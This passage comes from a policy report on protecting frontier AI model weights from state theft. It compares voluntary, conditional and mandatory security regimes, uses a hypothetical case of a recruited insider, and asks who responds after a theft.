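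But Lohn also thought China might steal weights to help its own industry and weaken American companies' position abroad. China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos model, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. Protecting weights therefore makes sense even for people who reject the Commission's race.

A government project would also face many of the developers' problems. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how to set one up and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They found that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that China could use for spying or sabotage, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that such a project would probably need tighter security than most existing sites for secret work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*,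 warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development with companies. Bringing the best researchers and models together reduces the number of places to guard, but a single break-in could then expose everything.

### A foreign service recruits an engineer

A foreign intelligence service could pay off the large debts of an engineer who has access to a developer's weights, then ask her for a copy a few months later.

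The warning signs would be scattered. An American agency might intercept messages about the engineer, colleagues might notice that she seems anxious, and the company's logs might show requests that her job does not explain. Ordinary monitoring can also miss a careful insider. According to the indictment quoted in Situational Awareness, Linwei Ding pasted Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A file of weights is far too large to copy this way, but the engineer could weaken a control that stops someone else from copying it.

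If government help is voluntary, the developer has to detect an insider trying to steal model weights mainly through its own monitoring, plus any warnings that agencies send. It might have asked government to screen her, but it did not have to, and it does not have to act on a warning, though a sensible company would cut off her access and call the FBI. The company pays for its monitoring, and taxpayers pay for the intelligence work. If she succeeds, prosecutors can charge her, but the company owes the government no penalty for ignoring the signs.

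Conditional support, such as IFP's bargain, would turn some of these choices into obligations. The clearest example is the authorisation that RAND proposed in 2025 for developers selling to federal agencies. A company would have to meet security requirements, report incidents and undergo periodic audits by an outside assessor. The assessor might discover that nobody reads the access logs but would be unlikely to identify one dishonest engineer. The company would pay for its own security and get federal business in return. If it broke the requirements, government could demand corrections and then suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A developer that never applied would have none of these obligations, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone there instead.

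A mandate would cover any developer whose models were risky enough. In the version RAND described, inspectors could visit, government testers could attack the company's systems, and employees could confidentially report managers who ignored a colleague's worrying behaviour. The company would have to report a significant break-in within 72 hours. It would pay its own compliance costs, and the public would probably pay for much of the regulator's work. If the company had skipped required measures, it could face fines or have to stop training models. If it had followed every rule and its weights were stolen anyway, the regulator would have to explain why the standard was too weak.

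None of these schemes settles what happens if the company and the investigators disagree. The company wants to remove the engineer's access at once, while the FBI may want her to stay in place until it has identified the people she reports to. RAND's 2024 measures for SL3 include honeypots, fake targets that expose anyone who tries to use them, so the company could let her copy a worthless file, which might satisfy both. But someone would need the authority to choose this option, and would have to take the blame if she reached the real weights another way.

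The penalties in RAND's three regimes also fall only on companies. If an agency knew about the recruitment and kept quiet to protect its source, the developer would lose its weights and might also face a fine from the regulator, but the agency would face no penalty. An independent review with access to secret files could at least establish what the agency had known.

### Who acts after a theft?

The proposals mostly dealt with preventing theft, and few assigned responsibility for what to do after a theft. RAND's 2024 study explicitly excluded planning to limit the harm once weights are stolen. Its measures from SL2 upwards include plans and money for responding quickly to incidents, but expelling an intruder from a company's systems does nothing about the copy the intruder took.

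After a theft, the developer would know best what had been taken and what the stolen model could do. Only government could impose sanctions or act against the thief abroad. Either the developer or government could warn other developers and likely victims, such as hospitals whose systems the model could help attack, so each might wait for the other. A duty to report a theft within 72 hours, as in SB 1047, would get the information to officials but would not specify who should act on it.

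The theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management shows how awkward it can be to respond to a breach. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish explained that the CIA kept its records elsewhere, so China could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats by checking which State Department staff were missing from the stolen files. The United States could not get the records back, so it had to limit what China could do with them by withdrawing officers from several countries.

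Responding to the theft of an AI model might mean fixing software before the thief can attack it. Lohn said that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, which made the companies even more attractive targets. A thief who took the list could start using it immediately. The companies that make the software would have to fix it, so dividing the work only between government and AI developers leaves out some of the people who would be needed most.

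A response may already be overdue. According to Harris and Harris, insiders at AI companies told Gladstone AI's investigators that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The sources were anonymous, and no public evidence confirms the claim. If it is true, the government learned of the thefts from worried employees, and there has been no visible response.

Hastings-Woodhouse assigned responsibility most clearly, but only for a project under direct government control. In that project, a specialised "geopolitics division" would track rivals' progress and prepare detailed plans for emergencies, including the theft of weights. Government could give the same job to an existing agency and leave AI development to companies.

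That agency would need to hear about a theft quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested reporting dangerous AI capabilities through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could also carry reports of stolen models. But according to the most detailed public account, from 1979, government officials wrote the messages and the NSA sent them, so a developer that discovered a theft would still have to know which official to call.
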